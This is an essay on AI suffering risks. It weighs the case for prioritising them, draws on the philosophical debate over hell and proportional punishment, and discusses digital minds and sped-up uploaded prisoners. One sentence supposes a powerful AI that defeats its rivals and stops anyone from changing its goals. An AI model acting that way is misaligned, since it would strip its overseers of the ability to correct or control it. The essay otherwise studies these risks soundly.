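# Whether extreme and prolonged suffering deserves special weight in AI risk priorities

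## Suffering risks from AI and the claim that they should come first

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is the risk of a suffering catastrophe, an event that would cause severe suffering on a scale far beyond all the suffering on Earth so far. Researchers began to write about such risks in the early 2010s, and most of them work in or near AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm. Much of that field focuses on the risk of human extinction. Those who study s-risks reply that extinction is not the worst thing that could happen, and some of them think that preventing suffering catastrophes should come first.

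AI matters to the argument chiefly because of digital minds, which run on a computer. Nobody has settled whether such a mind could feel anything. If it could, whoever controlled it could copy it, speed it up or keep it running indefinitely. Max Daniel opened the Center on Long-Term Risk's talk *S-risks* (2017) with a story from the television series *Black Mirror*. When Greta, an uploaded human mind, refuses to run her owner's smart home, a man speeds up her time so that she goes through months of solitary confinement in a few seconds. Such treatment might amount to a suffering catastrophe if it were inflicted on a vast population of minds like hers rather than on one.

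### What counts as a suffering risk

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), David Althaus and Lukas Gloor define suffering risks as "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts", a definition that later guides repeat. They measure significance against the suffering that we should expect in the future and could still influence. According to Mat Rozas's *Review of the book* (2023), Tobias Baumann's *Avoiding the Worst* (2022) defines these risks in terms of "astronomical amounts of total suffering on an unprecedented scale", which makes past suffering the comparison. If the future will contain a great deal of avoidable suffering anyway, an event could exceed everything in Earth's history and still be small beside the rest. The historical comparison is easier to apply because it does not require a forecast of all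 other future suffering.

Rozas thinks Baumann defines suffering risks too strictly. In *A typology of s-risks*, Baumann (2018) requires a suffering catastrophe to exceed current suffering by several orders of magnitude, and accepts that factory farming therefore does not qualify. Yet the industry has killed at least ten billion land animals a year since 1970, and about seventy billion in 2020, according to figures that Anthony DiGiovanni cites in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*. Rozas would rather count any possible future with substantial suffering. That would make suffering risks more familiar and more probable, but it would also considerably weaken the case for putting them first, which rests mostly on their scale.

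The word "total" creates more problems. Rozas imagines galaxies full of wonderful lives, each including a few minutes of very mild discomfort. The total discomfort would be astronomical, yet hardly anyone would call this future a catastrophe. Daniel's definition excludes this case because it requires severe suffering. DiGiovanni's also excludes it, because it requires large numbers of beings to undergo intense, involuntary suffering.

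Daniel compares risks by their scope (how many individuals an outcome affects) and their severity (how bad it is for each of them). Extinction would remove everything valuable from the human future, whereas a suffering catastrophe would add something terrible, and it could happen to beings who were never human or even within a flourishing civilisation. Althaus and Gloor imagine a future that contains 10³⁵ happy individuals and an event that creates 10²⁵ unhappy ones. Only one individual in ten billion is unhappy, but the unhappy still far outnumber all the humans who have ever lived.

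That example also fits poorly into a common classification. In the textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) treat suffering risks as a special class of existential risk, which they define as a threat from which humanity could never recover its full potential. Many suffering risks meet this definition, but the one in the example does so only if having so many miserable members is enough to make a civilisation miss its potential.

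A suffering catastrophe differs from an ordinary bad future in degree. Baumann (2020), in *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks*, describes three possible futures: one where technology and better morals have abolished severe suffering, one with about as much suffering as today, where factory farms or their equivalents still exist, and one with suffering on an astronomical scale. Only the last is a suffering catastrophe. A dystopia confined to Earth could easily belong in the middle case.

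### By-product, intention and nature

Baumann's typology sorts suffering risks by how the suffering comes about. In incidental risks, suffering is a by-product of pursuing something else, such as cheap meat, computation or scientific knowledge. The most efficient way to get it happens to hurt sentient beings, and those in charge are indifferent or will not pay for a painless alternative. Factory farming is the usual precedent, since, as Baumann (2017) notes, most people who buy its products do not approve of animal suffering in itself. Future versions might involve digital minds forced to do computational work, or detailed simulations whose inhabitants can feel.

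In an agential suffering risk, someone inflicts the suffering on purpose. The motive might be sadism, hatred of an outgroup or revenge. It might also be strategic. A party to an escalating conflict could threaten mass suffering to make the other side yield, and then carry out the threat. DiGiovanni emphasizes retribution. Few people want others to suffer indiscriminately, but many think that wrongdoers deserve to suffer beyond what deterrence or rehabilitation would require, and a ruler with advanced technology could act on that belief without limit.

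Natural suffering risks involve no powerful agent. Wild animals already make up the vast majority of sentient beings on Earth, and they endure hunger, disease, injury and predation. If similar life exists on many planets, the suffering there could be astronomical, and a civilisation that could relieve it might not do so, out of indifference or respect for untouched nature. If humans carried wildlife to other planets, Baumann would count the resulting suffering as incidental rather than natural. He considers natural risks less worrying than the others because there is little sign that life is common in the universe.

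### The argument and its premises

A tempting argument for putting suffering risks first is that we should prevent the worst risks, and these are the worst. Daniel, who wants people to take suffering risks seriously, rejects it. A risk can be the worst in scope and severity and still be a poor target, because it is too improbable, because nobody can do anything about it, or because enough people are already at work on it. Baumann and DiGiovanni therefore rest the case on three premises:

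1. Longtermism: improving the far future is among the most important things we can do now.
2. Suffering focus: preventing intense suffering is a leading moral duty, in theory or at least in practice.
3. Worst-case focus: the best way to reduce future suffering is to avert the worst outcomes.

Longtermism's moral claim is fairly simple. A being's welfare does not matter less because the being lives later, and future beings will probably far outnumber those alive now. It is harder to show that we can affect the long-term future. Baumann points out that later decisions can undo most of what we do today, and that in a very large future each contribution is diluted among those of countless other agents. He allows that this dilution might exactly cancel the astronomical stakes, unless the present generation is unusually well placed to influence the future. DiGiovanni replies that the world might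 soon enter a state that it will not leave for a very long time. An AI powerful enough to defeat its rivals and stop anyone from changing its goals could create such a state, and people could influence the first such AI without having to predict the next million years. Longtermism, as the argument uses it, therefore depends on a judgement about how much anyone can now do about AI.

Under total utilitarianism, the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of welfare, with suffering counted as negative. In a world where a hundred people have lives worth +5 each and ten people have lives worth −20 each, in some invented unit, the good lives add up to 500 and the bad ones to −200, for a total of 300. A total utilitarian would therefore prefer this world to an empty one. Philosophers call it offsetting when enough happiness makes up for the suffering in the overall value of an outcome.

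Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that give preventing suffering more weight than creating happiness. Someone with a moderate view of this kind might count every unit of suffering three times. The same small world then scores 500 − 3 × 200, or −100, which makes it worse than an empty world. Althaus and Gloor call the amount of happiness a person thinks is needed to counterbalance a given amount of suffering that person's normative exchange rate. The total utilitarian's rate is 1 and the moderate's is 3. The small world has 2.5 units of happiness for each unit of suffering, which is enough for the total utilitarian but not for the moderate. Althaus and Gloor apply the same test to the survival of humanity. Reducing extinction risk is good by a person's own values, they argue, only if the ratio of happiness to suffering that the person expects in the future exceeds their exchange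 rate. Althaus and Gloor expect more happiness than suffering if the two count equally, so their argument depends more on the exchange rate than on pessimism about the future.

Some people hold that no exchange rate exists. They give preventing suffering lexical priority, meaning that no amount of any other good can outweigh preventing any amount of suffering. On this view, adding a trillion more happy people to the small world would not outweigh its ten miserable lives. Most people would find that absurd if the ten had mild headaches, so a defender may add a threshold of suffering above which the strict priority begins. Magnus Vinding comes close to such a view in *The Principle of Sympathy for Intense Suffering*, where he ranks the interest in avoiding extreme suffering above everything else.

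Someone can also come to focus on suffering through the Asymmetry, the view that creating a miserable life is bad while creating a happy one is at best neutral. If nobody in the small world exists yet, the hundred good lives are no reason to create it and the ten bad ones are a reason not to. The Asymmetry concerns only the creation of lives, and DiGiovanni notes that someone who accepts it may still care as much about making existing people happy as about relieving their pain. But Baumann thinks the Asymmetry combined with longtermism could justify a focus on suffering risks without any stricter doctrine.

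AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a polemic against the influence of utilitarians at AI companies, also opposes total utilitarianism, but over its implications for pleasure rather than suffering. If AIs could feel more pleasure than humans from the same resources, maximizing total happiness might mean replacing humanity with blissful machines. The essay's evidence is largely personal ties between AI company staff and the effective altruism movement, together with a researcher's estimate that about 10% of AI professionals would accept human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior. This shows that the view has adherents in influential places, but it is much weaker evidence that the view steers what the companies do. The essay doesn't support suffering-focused ethics either. It recommends caring about others in proportion to how closely we are connected with them,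 which would give little weight to the torment of distant digital minds.

Whether the focus on suffering is justified depends on how bad intense and prolonged suffering is, whether happiness can offset it, and how to compare futures that contain both happy and tormented lives. It also depends on whether we may expose some individuals to a risk of torment to benefit others. Facts matter too, since a total utilitarian could accept the focus in practice if they found that a given amount of effort prevents more suffering than it could create happiness.

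The focus on worst cases relies on expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. By this measure, a 1% chance of injuring a million people is worse than a certainty of injuring a thousand, because it amounts to 10,000 expected injuries. Baumann applies the same reasoning to his three futures. He argues that the increase from the present level of suffering to an astronomical one is so much larger than the decrease from the present level to zero that preventing the catastrophe matters most, even allowing for its lower probability.

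*Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?* (2021) explains that, if this is right, it would be worth studying particular disasters and how to block them. If expected suffering is instead spread over many middling futures, measures that help a little in all of them would be better. The reasoning also invites fanaticism, which means letting a tiny probability of an enormous outcome override any likely but smaller one. Rozas faults Baumann's book for passing over this problem, but admits that nobody has a good alternative to expected value. The premise therefore depends both on how likely suffering catastrophes are and on how to treat very small probabilities.

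Baumann endorses moderate versions of all three premises and rejects the strong ones. He thinks work on suffering risks is valuable, but not orders of magnitude more valuable than other work. The claim that suffering risks should come first is stronger than this, so a person could agree with nearly everything Baumann writes and still reject it.

### Why the debate about hell is a useful test

Christian and Muslim thinkers have warned of extreme and unending suffering for centuries, and their debate about hell is the oldest sustained argument over whether anything could justify it. Many of the questions in that debate also apply to suffering catastrophes, such as whether a person could deserve endless punishment, whether endless pain differs from very long pain in kind or only in amount, and whether the joy of the saved could make up for the torment of the damned. People have worked on these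 questions for a very long time without thinking of AI, so their answers are a check on arguments that might otherwise look convincing only because they are new.

The comparison with hell also raises the question of how to treat small probabilities. Daniel describes Pascal's wager as the argument that hell is so bad that one should take care to avoid it even if one thinks it very unlikely. He distinguishes this from the case for reducing suffering risks, arguing that the wager relies on one arbitrarily chosen set of scriptures, whereas fears about digital minds draw on science and on what we know of technology. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* adds that suffering catastrophes could arise in many unrelated ways, so the chance of at least one is higher than the chance of any in particular. The philosopher Eric Sampson defines a religious catastrophe as one in which trillions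 of people or more go to hell for rejecting the true God or religion. He argues that effective altruists should, by their own secular standards, rate such a catastrophe at least as bad and as probable as those they already work on. Anyone who worries about suffering catastrophes but sets hell aside needs a reason that doesn't apply to both.

### A funder with two proposals

A funder might have two good applications but only enough money for one. One team wants to reduce the risk that AI kills everyone, and the other wants to reduce the risk of suffering catastrophes, perhaps by studying how conflicts between powerful AI systems might escalate and how to defuse them. The funder believes both teams are competent and both dangers are real.

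The programmes overlap because some technical work on AI would reduce both dangers, but other measures mainly reduce one. Daniel gives the toy example of an AI built to shut itself down after a thousand years, which would do little to prevent extinction but would end any torment the AI was causing. A disaster shelter, by contrast, may keep people alive without changing what kind of future they have. The funder would have little to decide if every future in which humanity survived were about equally good. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that these futures are not all about equally good, and that existential risk should not be the sole priority, because many measures can improve the long-term future in other ways.

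Althaus and Gloor compare work against extinction to buying lottery tickets over the possible futures, of which a few are utopias, many are mixed and some are horrifying. Work on suffering would try to remove the worst futures from the draw. Some of these could happen even after human extinction, since an AI that outlived us could go on creating minds that suffer.

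## Testing the comparison with eternal punishment

Most philosophical objections to hell rest on the proportionality principle, which holds that a punishment must be no worse than the wrong it punishes. Marilyn McCord Adams (1975), in *Hell and the God of Justice*, gave the objection its classic modern form. She took as her target the belief that God will condemn some people to everlasting torment, with no happiness and no hope of escape, as punishment for what they did before the day of judgement. The argument against that belief runs as follows:

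1. People live for a finite time and can do only a finite amount of wrong.
2. A punishment must be no worse than the wrong it punishes.
3. Endless torment is infinitely bad, and therefore worse than any finite wrong.
4. So nobody can deserve endless torment.

The first premise allows for very great wrongs. Vlad the Impaler had many victims, but their number was finite, and each suffered for a finite time. The second premise sets a maximum punishment but no minimum, so a judge can still be merciful.

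The third premise requires less than it seems to. Suppose a torturer puts a million victims through a year of agony each, and deserves a year of agony for each of them. His deserved punishment would end after a million years, but an endless sentence would continue. Worse crimes would deserve a longer punishment, but still a finite one. Effingham thinks that even Vlad must have served his time after twenty-six million years (*Would God Really Send Me to Hell for Stealing a Wispa Bar?*, 2024). The argument assumes that the torment never fades. If its intensity halved every century, an eternity of it would add up to no more than two centuries at the original intensity. But if the torment stays as bad as it started, a critic can use the argument without settling whether endless suffering is infinitely bad in some further sense.

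The philosopher David Lewis left a harsher version in outline when he died, and Philip Kitcher turned it into the essay *Divine Evil* (2007), as Stephanie Lewis relates in Loewer and Schaffer's *A Companion to David Lewis* (2015). According to Antony (2007), in *Philosophers without Gods*, Lewis thought that the evils God himself perpetrates, most obviously hell, challenge belief more strongly than the evils he fails to prevent, which philosophers usually focus on. The complaint could be that the damned do not deserve their punishment, or that they do, but it was still monstrous to create people who could end up deserving it.

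The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heaven and Hell in Christian Thought* reports that virtually all Christian theologians regard the popular view that the afterlife simply repays good and bad lives as too crude. But a defender of endless torment who accepts the proportionality principle must show either that people do infinite wrong or that God does not impose hell as a punishment.

### Whether a finite person can do infinite wrong

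The traditional reply is that every sin wrongs God as well as its human victim, and that a wrong against an infinitely great being is infinite. Anselm, the eleventh-century theologian, argued that acting immorally disobeys God's commands. Thomas Aquinas appealed to the idea that injuring a prince is worse than injuring a commoner. Jonathan Edwards, a preacher in eighteenth-century New England, argued that we owe others love and honour in proportion to their worthiness, so our obligation to God is infinite, and so is the wrong of breaking it.

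The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hell* sets out the common argument for infinite punishment. Other things being equal, a crime is more serious the higher the status of its victim. God's status is infinitely high, and all sin is a crime against God. More serious crimes should receive more serious punishments, so all sin should receive an infinitely serious one, including, in Effingham's example, the theft of a chocolate bar.

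Some ordinary judgements support the first step. Most people think killing a human being is worse than killing a neighbour's dog. But most sins would wrong God only indirectly, through a creature he cares about, and status seems to matter much less for indirect wrongs. Killing a saint's best friend is no worse than killing a criminal's best friend. A defender can answer that saints and criminals are both human, and that only differences between kinds of being count. The comparison with princes is weaker. Courts punish attacks on presidents more severely than attacks on other people, but Effingham attributes this to deterrence, since democracy would suffer if people regularly threw eggs at politicians. Offending God would not harm the universe in a similar way.

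It also seems unjust to give every sin the same eternal punishment, when courts distinguish a planned murder from one committed in a rage. Defenders can reply that the worst sinners get harsher conditions for the same infinite time. Punishment would then vary with the sin, but even the mildest sinners would still get an infinite sentence, which was the original objection.

Effingham defends the traditional reply before arguing against it. He divides it into two claims, that every immoral act injures God and that any act which injures God merits infinite punishment. He rejects Anselm's support for the first claim because isolated tribespeople have never heard of God's commands and atheists may reasonably think them fictional. His stronger argument appeals to outrage. Someone who urinates on a church wall, unaware that a busload of nuns is watching, has still wronged the nuns. God witnesses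 every act and, being morally perfect, feels the right amount of outrage at each. Effingham has to add that outrage counts against an act only if the act would have been wrong unwitnessed, since otherwise dancing would be a sin whenever it upset a minister. He also appeals to God's love. British and American courts hear from a murder victim's family before sentencing, and if God loves everyone, he is in the same position as the family for every victim.

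For the second claim, he replaces status with virtue. Stealing £100,000 from a doctor who volunteers at weekends seems to merit a heavier punishment than stealing it from a crooked politician. If punishment rises with the victim's virtue, and God is infinitely virtuous, it seems that the punishment for wronging God must be infinite.

A quantity can keep rising forever without passing a fixed limit. Effingham's example is an endless series of cheques for £250, £125, £62.50 and so on, which together are worth only £500. Punishment could work in the same way. Suppose the right sentence for some theft is 10 − 9/*v* days, where *v* is the victim's virtue and an ordinary person scores 1. Robbing an ordinary person earns one day in prison, robbing someone nine times as virtuous earns nine days, and robbing someone ninety times as virtuous earns 9.9. The sentence always rises with the victim's virtue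 but never exceeds ten days, however good the victim is.

Effingham thinks that our judgements follow a curve of this shape. The fine for urinating on the church might rise from £25 to £35 because of the nuns, but even a large group of saints would not justify cutting off the offender's hand. One might object that our judgements about mortals are no guide to God, and that the curve could rise to infinity once virtue is great enough. Effingham agrees that it could, but concludes that the traditional reply shows only that there is no contradiction in believing that wrongs against God merit endless torment. The evidence we have, all from human cases, suggests that they do not.

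Ethan Muse, a Catholic, has defended a recent version in which the wrongness of an offence depends on the victim's dignity, roughly how worthy the victim is of good treatment. Matthew Adelstein replies in *Do We Deserve Infinite Suffering?* that if wrongness rises with the victim's virtue, it should level off, as Effingham also thinks. He also questions whether a perfect being must have infinite dignity, since a being who always does the right thing might have only twice the dignity of someone disposed to do it half the time.

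Some of Adelstein's other objections are weaker. He argues that if everybody deserves infinite suffering and deserved suffering is good, then whoever invented anaesthetics did something terrible. Muse could answer that suffering is good only when the right authority imposes it as punishment, so a toothache does not serve justice. Adelstein anticipates part of this answer. He points out that states punish all sorts of wrongs, and argues that if it would be wrong to bake Hitler a cake, it should be wrong to do favours for anyone who deserves infinitely worse than a prison sentence. But this reply will have little force for someone who thinks sins against God are for God alone to deal with.

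His point about intensity is harder to answer. After any finite time, a person who deserves infinite punishment has received no measurable fraction of it. God could therefore double the pain of hell every millisecond, forever, and still punish that person less than they deserve. If people deserve infinite punishment, the proportionality principle places no limit on how severely they may be punished.

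Muse also argues that we should distrust our intuitions against hell because wise and holy people have disagreed with them. The Catholic saints Padre Pio and Alphonsus Liguori thought that they themselves deserved damnation. Adelstein answers that, by the same reasoning, Muse should distrust his own assessment of Catholic miracles, which other intelligent people reject. He adds that almost no non-religious person has ever thought that people deserve to suffer forever. This is some evidence against the view, although we would expect few people to hold it without the religion that teaches it.

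### Going on sinning, and choosing hell

The first premise would also fail if the wrongdoing never stopped. Kenneth Einar Himma's article *Eternally Incorrigible* (2003) discusses this defence, known as the continuing-sin response. On this view, the damned go on hating God and one another, and each new sin earns them more punishment. If the sins they commit each year add at least a year to the sentence, it never ends, even though no single sin deserves more than a finite term.

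This respects the proportionality principle, but it gives up the doctrine that Adams described, in which people suffer for ever because of what they did before the judgement. Their earthly sins would now merit only a finite term, so they would stay in hell for ever only if they kept sinning for ever. It would be surprising if nobody ever stopped when they were free to. If God has removed their ability to stop, it is hard to see why he should blame them for continuing. It is also doubtful that someone who curses in agony deserves as much agony again for doing so.

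Many modern defenders of hell prefer to describe it as the result of a free choice rather than a judicial sentence. On this free will view, God wants people to love him, and love has to be free, so he allows people to refuse him permanently. The suffering of hell includes at least having to live with the character one has made for oneself.

Thomas Talbott, who believes that God will eventually save everyone, thinks nobody could freely make this choice. Anyone who fully understood what union with God and separation from him would be like, and still rejected God, would be too irrational to count as free. A person who did not understand would be rejecting a mistaken idea of God, which God could keep correcting.

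Rooney (2024), in *‘Hell? Yes!’*, denies that choosing hell requires any such understanding. Someone who decides to drink water has thereby decided not to drink milk, even if they never thought about milk. On the classical Christian account, someone who commits a serious sin has likewise preferred something else to God, whether or not they were thinking about God. Ignorance also does not always excuse a wrong. A person who commits a sexual assault often has little idea of what it will do to the victim, and that lack of care is a large part of the wrong.

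Rooney calls his reasons Moorean, after the philosopher G. E. Moore, who held that some ordinary beliefs are more certain than any argument against them. Christians who are sure that people commit serious sins through their own fault may reject any premise that implies people cannot. This is a reasonable defence for people who already hold the classical account of sin, but it gives others no reason to accept the doctrine of hell, and Rooney does not claim that it does.

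His example of the assailant also falls short of what would justify an infinite punishment. In *All Philosophers Go to Hell*, Aikin and Aleksander (2014) grant for the sake of argument that sins are infinite crimes, but argue that a person deserves the full punishment only if they knowingly chose the crime as an infinite one. They take their examples from Dante's *Inferno*, including Francesca, who is damned for adultery but blames God and love and plainly hasn't grasped why she is there. An assailant could have worked out that the victim would suffer, but it is much less clear that a little more thought would have shown Francesca that her affair was infinitely wrong.

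The appeal to choice changes the question from what people deserve to what others may let them do to themselves. Parents should let their children make some mistakes, but few would stand by while a young child attempted suicide. Rooney argues that we have no general duty to make other people want what is right. He may be right, but one can relieve a person's agony without reforming them. God could also let the damned cease to exist. One reply is that he keeps them alive in the hope that they will repent, as we would stop a depressed teenager from dying. But then hell might be temporary, and the proportionality argument is an objection to eternal punishment.

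Even if some people deserved endless torment, that would not explain why God inflicts it. Harris (2025), in *The Problem of Hell, Efficacious Grace, and Skeptical Infernalism*, points out that Christians believe God justly saves people who do not merit it. If God can justly treat some people better than they deserve, justice does not require him to damn the rest. In Harris's account, a good can justify suffering only if it is at least as good as the suffering is bad and there was no less terrible way to get it. Saving a friend from walking in front of a truck would not justify shooting him in the leg if a shout would have stopped him.

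### Sider's line between heaven and hell

Theodore Sider's objection in *Hell and Vagueness* (2002) rests on the assumptions that everyone ends up in one of two places, that one is far worse than the other, that each has some people in it, and that God controls the criterion for admission. Sider adds a requirement he calls the proportionality of justice, which forbids treating people very differently when they differ only slightly in the relevant respects. This requirement compares the treatment of two people, whereas the proportionality principle compares a punishment with a wrong, so Sider's objection does not depend on how much anyone deserves.

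Suppose God decides who goes to heaven and who goes to hell by counting the obscenities each person has uttered, and that there are no gaps in the range of counts among everyone who has ever lived. Then someone in hell must have sworn just once more than someone in heaven. No just God would treat these two people so differently. The same problem arises if he judges by charitable gifts, kindness, or any mixture of things that come in degrees.

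Many Christians would say that people are saved by faith rather than by their score. Sider replies that faith has borderline cases too, such as the drunkard who sincerely repents every Sunday and relapses every Monday. He imagines a long series of people, from the clearly faithful to the clearly faithless, each almost exactly like the next. If everybody must go to heaven or hell, someone in the series is the first to go to hell, while the almost identical person just before them goes to heaven. Sending all the borderline cases to heaven would not solve the problem, because there is no sharp line between them and the clearly faithless either.

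An exact boundary for faith would not make the difference between Goofus and Gallant any more important than it looks. Some philosophers think that vague words have exact boundaries that we cannot discover, so that losing one particular hair makes a man bald. If they are right, God would know where the boundary of faith lies. But a man who learned that the hair he lost this morning had made him bald would have no more reason to mourn it than the hair he lost yesterday.

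Sider takes more seriously the parable in which a landowner pays the men who worked for one hour as much as those who worked all day. The landowner wrongs nobody, because he pays everyone at least what he promised. God might likewise give Goofus what he deserves and be generous to Gallant. Sider answers that landowners have limited funds, and that handing out an unexpected bonus is different from rescuing one of two nearly identical people from horrible agony. He also suspects that few Christians would want to call God whimsical.

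This also undermines an advantage that Effingham claims for the traditional reply. He argues that if the slightest sin deserves hell, there is no arbitrary number of sins at which damnation begins. He is right about who deserves hell, but if some people who deserve it go to heaven, God needs a criterion for mercy, and Goofus and Gallant can fall on opposite sides of it.

The simplest response is to deny that heaven and hell are the only final destinations. Joaquin (2019), in *Hell, Heaven, Neither, or Both*, distinguishes three ways of doing so, and *Divine Evil* describes an afterlife in which people discover who they are instead of going to bliss or torment. Purgatory does not add a third final destination, since everyone in it eventually reaches heaven. Speaks (2014), in *Heaven and hell*, lists another response among the main ones, that people go to hell only by choice. But people turn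 away from God to different degrees, and if their fate reflected how far they had turned, Sider would expect a range of fates rather than two.

His argument requires only that hell be much worse than heaven, not that it be endless, so it is relevant outside theology. Suppose a law protected digital minds that scored above some threshold on a test of sentience and let owners do as they liked with the rest. Two almost identical minds could then receive completely different treatment. Human lawmakers have an excuse that God lacks, because they know too little and have to draw a line somewhere. But that would excuse an ordinary difference in benefits much better than it would excuse leaving one of the two minds to be tormented.

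### What carries over to AI

Nearly all the victims of a suffering catastrophe would be innocent. Someone who forces a digital mind to do painful computational work, for example, is not punishing it for anything. The proportionality principle still applies, but only trivially, because an innocent being deserves no punishment and any torment is therefore more than it deserves. This is true however long the torment lasts and however many victims there are.

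If AI killed eight billion people, they would not have deserved that either. The principle implies that extinction and torment are both wrong, but not which is worse, so the funder with two proposals cannot use it to choose between them.

The comparison might still seem to yield a ranking. Critics of hell would presumably think that even someone who deliberately killed all of humanity doesn't deserve endless torment, because a punishment must be no worse than the wrong. If so, the endless torment of one individual would have to be worse than human extinction. Accepting that would make it much easier to argue for putting suffering risks first.

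The inference does not hold up. What people deserve depends on what they intended and understood as well as the harm they do, and there may be a limit to how much guilt any human being can carry. Someone can believe that no torturer should suffer even a day of torture without believing that a day of torture is worse than everything the torturer did. Many people also count the loss of all future generations as part of what makes extinction bad. That loss may be far greater than the harm to those who die, and the debate about hell doesn't show how to weigh it. Finally, the inference is about torment that never ends, but computers need energy, and even a catastrophe that lasted a billion years would be finite.

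The judgement that unending torment is more than any finite wrong deserves does carry over. It needs no belief in God, and several of the defences of hell that reject it rely on features that only God has. Neither a human ruler nor an AI is infinitely great or good, so an insult to either is an ordinary insult. A ruler who kept an uploaded dissident in torment could still use the continuing-sin response, with all its faults, by treating each new curse as a new offence. The judgement also has a finite version, which holds that for any given wrong, some finite length of undiminished torment is already too much. This version is more useful here because it applies to machines that will one day stop, although it does not establish how a long torment compares with other evils that befall the innocent.

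Harris's test for excuses also still applies without God. Suppose a company gets a medical breakthrough from simulations whose inhabitants feel pain. The breakthrough does not excuse the pain if slower or more expensive methods would have produced the same result painlessly. The appeal to choice fails for any mind that someone created for the job, since it never had the chance to refuse. And people who agreed to have their minds uploaded did not choose a thousand years of agony if they had no idea that an owner could inflict it.

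Unlike damnation, any suffering of digital minds would not be decided by a just judge. Most critics of hell argue that because God is good, there is no hell, or nobody stays in it for ever. Sider concludes that hell as usually conceived cannot exist. Someone who finds this convincing can stop fearing damnation, but the argument offers no such reassurance about AI. Those who control digital minds may be cruel, careless or under commercial pressure, and they can act unjustly. Another difference is that religious doctrine holds that the damned exist for ever, whereas it is an empirical question whether digital minds can suffer and how long anyone could or would keep them running.

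Lewis's second complaint, about creating people who may end up in hell, fits AI better than the proportionality argument does, because it does not depend on whether the victims are guilty. Whoever builds a population of digital minds creates beings who could be tormented. The proportionality principle does not address whether it is acceptable to impose that risk on them.

### Longer sentences for the guilty

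The principle applies directly to one kind of suffering catastrophe, which is punishment prolonged by technology. In this case the victim may be guilty and a court may be in charge. The philosopher Rebecca Roache discussed this possibility in *Enhanced Punishment* (2013), a post on the University of Oxford's Practical Ethics blog. She had in mind the case of Daniel Pelka, a four-year-old English boy who died after his mother and her partner starved and beat him. Both received life sentences with a minimum of thirty years. Roache asked whether technology might one day make sentences fit such crimes better.

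Doctors who learned to extend human life could keep prisoners alive for a sentence of several centuries. Drugs might make time seem to pass more slowly. Or the state could upload a criminal's mind to a computer and speed it up. Roache calculates that at a million times normal speed, the criminal would serve a thousand years in eight and a half hours, at much less expense to the taxpayer. The following year, she told the magazine *Aeon* that she also wanted to look at today's punishments from the point of view of the future.

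Death has always limited how much of a sentence a prisoner can serve. American courts sometimes hand down terms of several hundred years, but everyone understands that the prisoner will die first. Without that limit, courts would have to set terms they intended prisoners to serve in full. They would also need to decide whether to count the time the prisoner experiences or the ordinary time that passes outside. If thirty years is the right punishment for a crime, the prisoner should presumably experience thirty years, which would take about sixteen minutes at Roache's speed. A prisoner held at that speed for thirty years of ordinary time would experience thirty million years.

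It is less obvious whether a thousand years could ever be proportionate. Daniel Pelka lost perhaps eighty years of life, after months of hunger and pain. Matching that time year for year would give a sentence far shorter than a thousand years. But a year in a decent prison is much less bad than a year of starvation, and a retributivist could argue that it takes a great many years of prison to equal one of starvation. The principle does not settle how many, but it does exclude a sentence with no end, or one so long that nobody could seriously believe the crime was worse than the punishment, even for people whose crimes make a life sentence look inadequate.

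Punishing uploaded minds raises further problems. If the state punishes a copy while the original lives on, the copy remembers committing the crime, but the original goes unpunished. If it makes ten copies and punishes them all, it inflicts ten sentences for one crime. After nine hundred years in prison, a mind may also have so little in common with the person who went in that it is unclear whom further imprisonment would punish.

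Courts also make mistakes, and they discover them at human speed. If a technician started the sentence in the evening and came back eight hours later, the prisoner would already have served more than nine hundred years. If the prisoner were innocent and the appeal took a year, the judgement would come a million years too late in the prisoner's time.

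## Measuring how bad prolonged and intense suffering is

Other things being equal, a pain is worse the more intense it is and the longer it lasts. If its intensity is constant, the simplest measure of its badness is intensity multiplied by duration, so two years of it are twice as bad as one. This measure works reasonably well for ordinary pains, but it is much less clear how to apply it to a torment that never ends, to a mind that runs a thousand times faster than ours, or to a pain far more intense than anything most people have felt.

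### Endless and infinite suffering

Suppose the first year of torment counts as one unit of badness. If every later year is equally bad, the total grows without limit, but if each year is half as bad as the one before, the total never exceeds two units.

An endless torment can be infinitely bad in total even if it fades towards nothing. Suppose year *n* is 1/*n* as bad as the first, so that the second year is half as bad and the third a third as bad. Years 3 and 4 together add more than half of the first year's badness, and so do years 5 to 8, years 9 to 16, and every further doubling of the time. The total therefore grows without limit, though very slowly. It passes ten times the first year's badness only in year 12,367, and twenty times only after about 272 million years. Whether an endless torment is infinitely bad therefore depends on how quickly it fades.

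Cain (2002), in *On the problem of hell*, uses the difference between endless and infinite suffering to answer the objection that no finite sin deserves an infinite punishment. He doesn't use the example of a fading pain, because the damned would eventually feel well enough to be happy, and he assumes that hell excludes happiness. Instead, he uses an example from relativity. A space traveller's watch runs slower relative to clocks on Earth as he gets closer to the speed of light. Suppose he keeps accelerating, so that his watch advances an hour during the first day on Earth, half an hour during the second, a quarter of an hour during the third, and so on. If he has a headache that never eases, it lasts for ever from Earth's point of view, but he never suffers more than two hours of it.

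Cain then imagines God confronting a wicked man with the truth about his life. The experience is agonising and, for the man, brief, but it never ends. His situation is hopeless because he has no time left to change his mind. Cain offers this only as a consistent story and admits he does not know what time would be like in hell. The story concedes a lot for a defence of the traditional doctrine, since the man suffers for less than a day, and people who feared damnation feared something much worse. But Cain is right that we cannot tell how much suffering a torment contains just from knowing that it has no end.

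Machines would probably run out of energy before they produced an infinite total of suffering, but the finite totals could still be vast. A billion years of torment is as long as 12.5 million human lives of eighty years each. People often get used to bad conditions, but a digital mind might not, because someone who could restore it to an earlier state could make every year as bad as the first.

### Whether felt time or clock time counts

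Rebecca Roache imagines a prisoner who experiences a thousand years in eight and a half hours. To judge how bad this sentence is, we need to know whether to count the experienced years or the hours on the clock. The same question could arise for any fast digital mind. Andreas Mogensen notes in *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025) that electronic circuits can carry signals millions of times faster than neurons, so a digital copy of a human brain might experience many lifetimes in a few hours.

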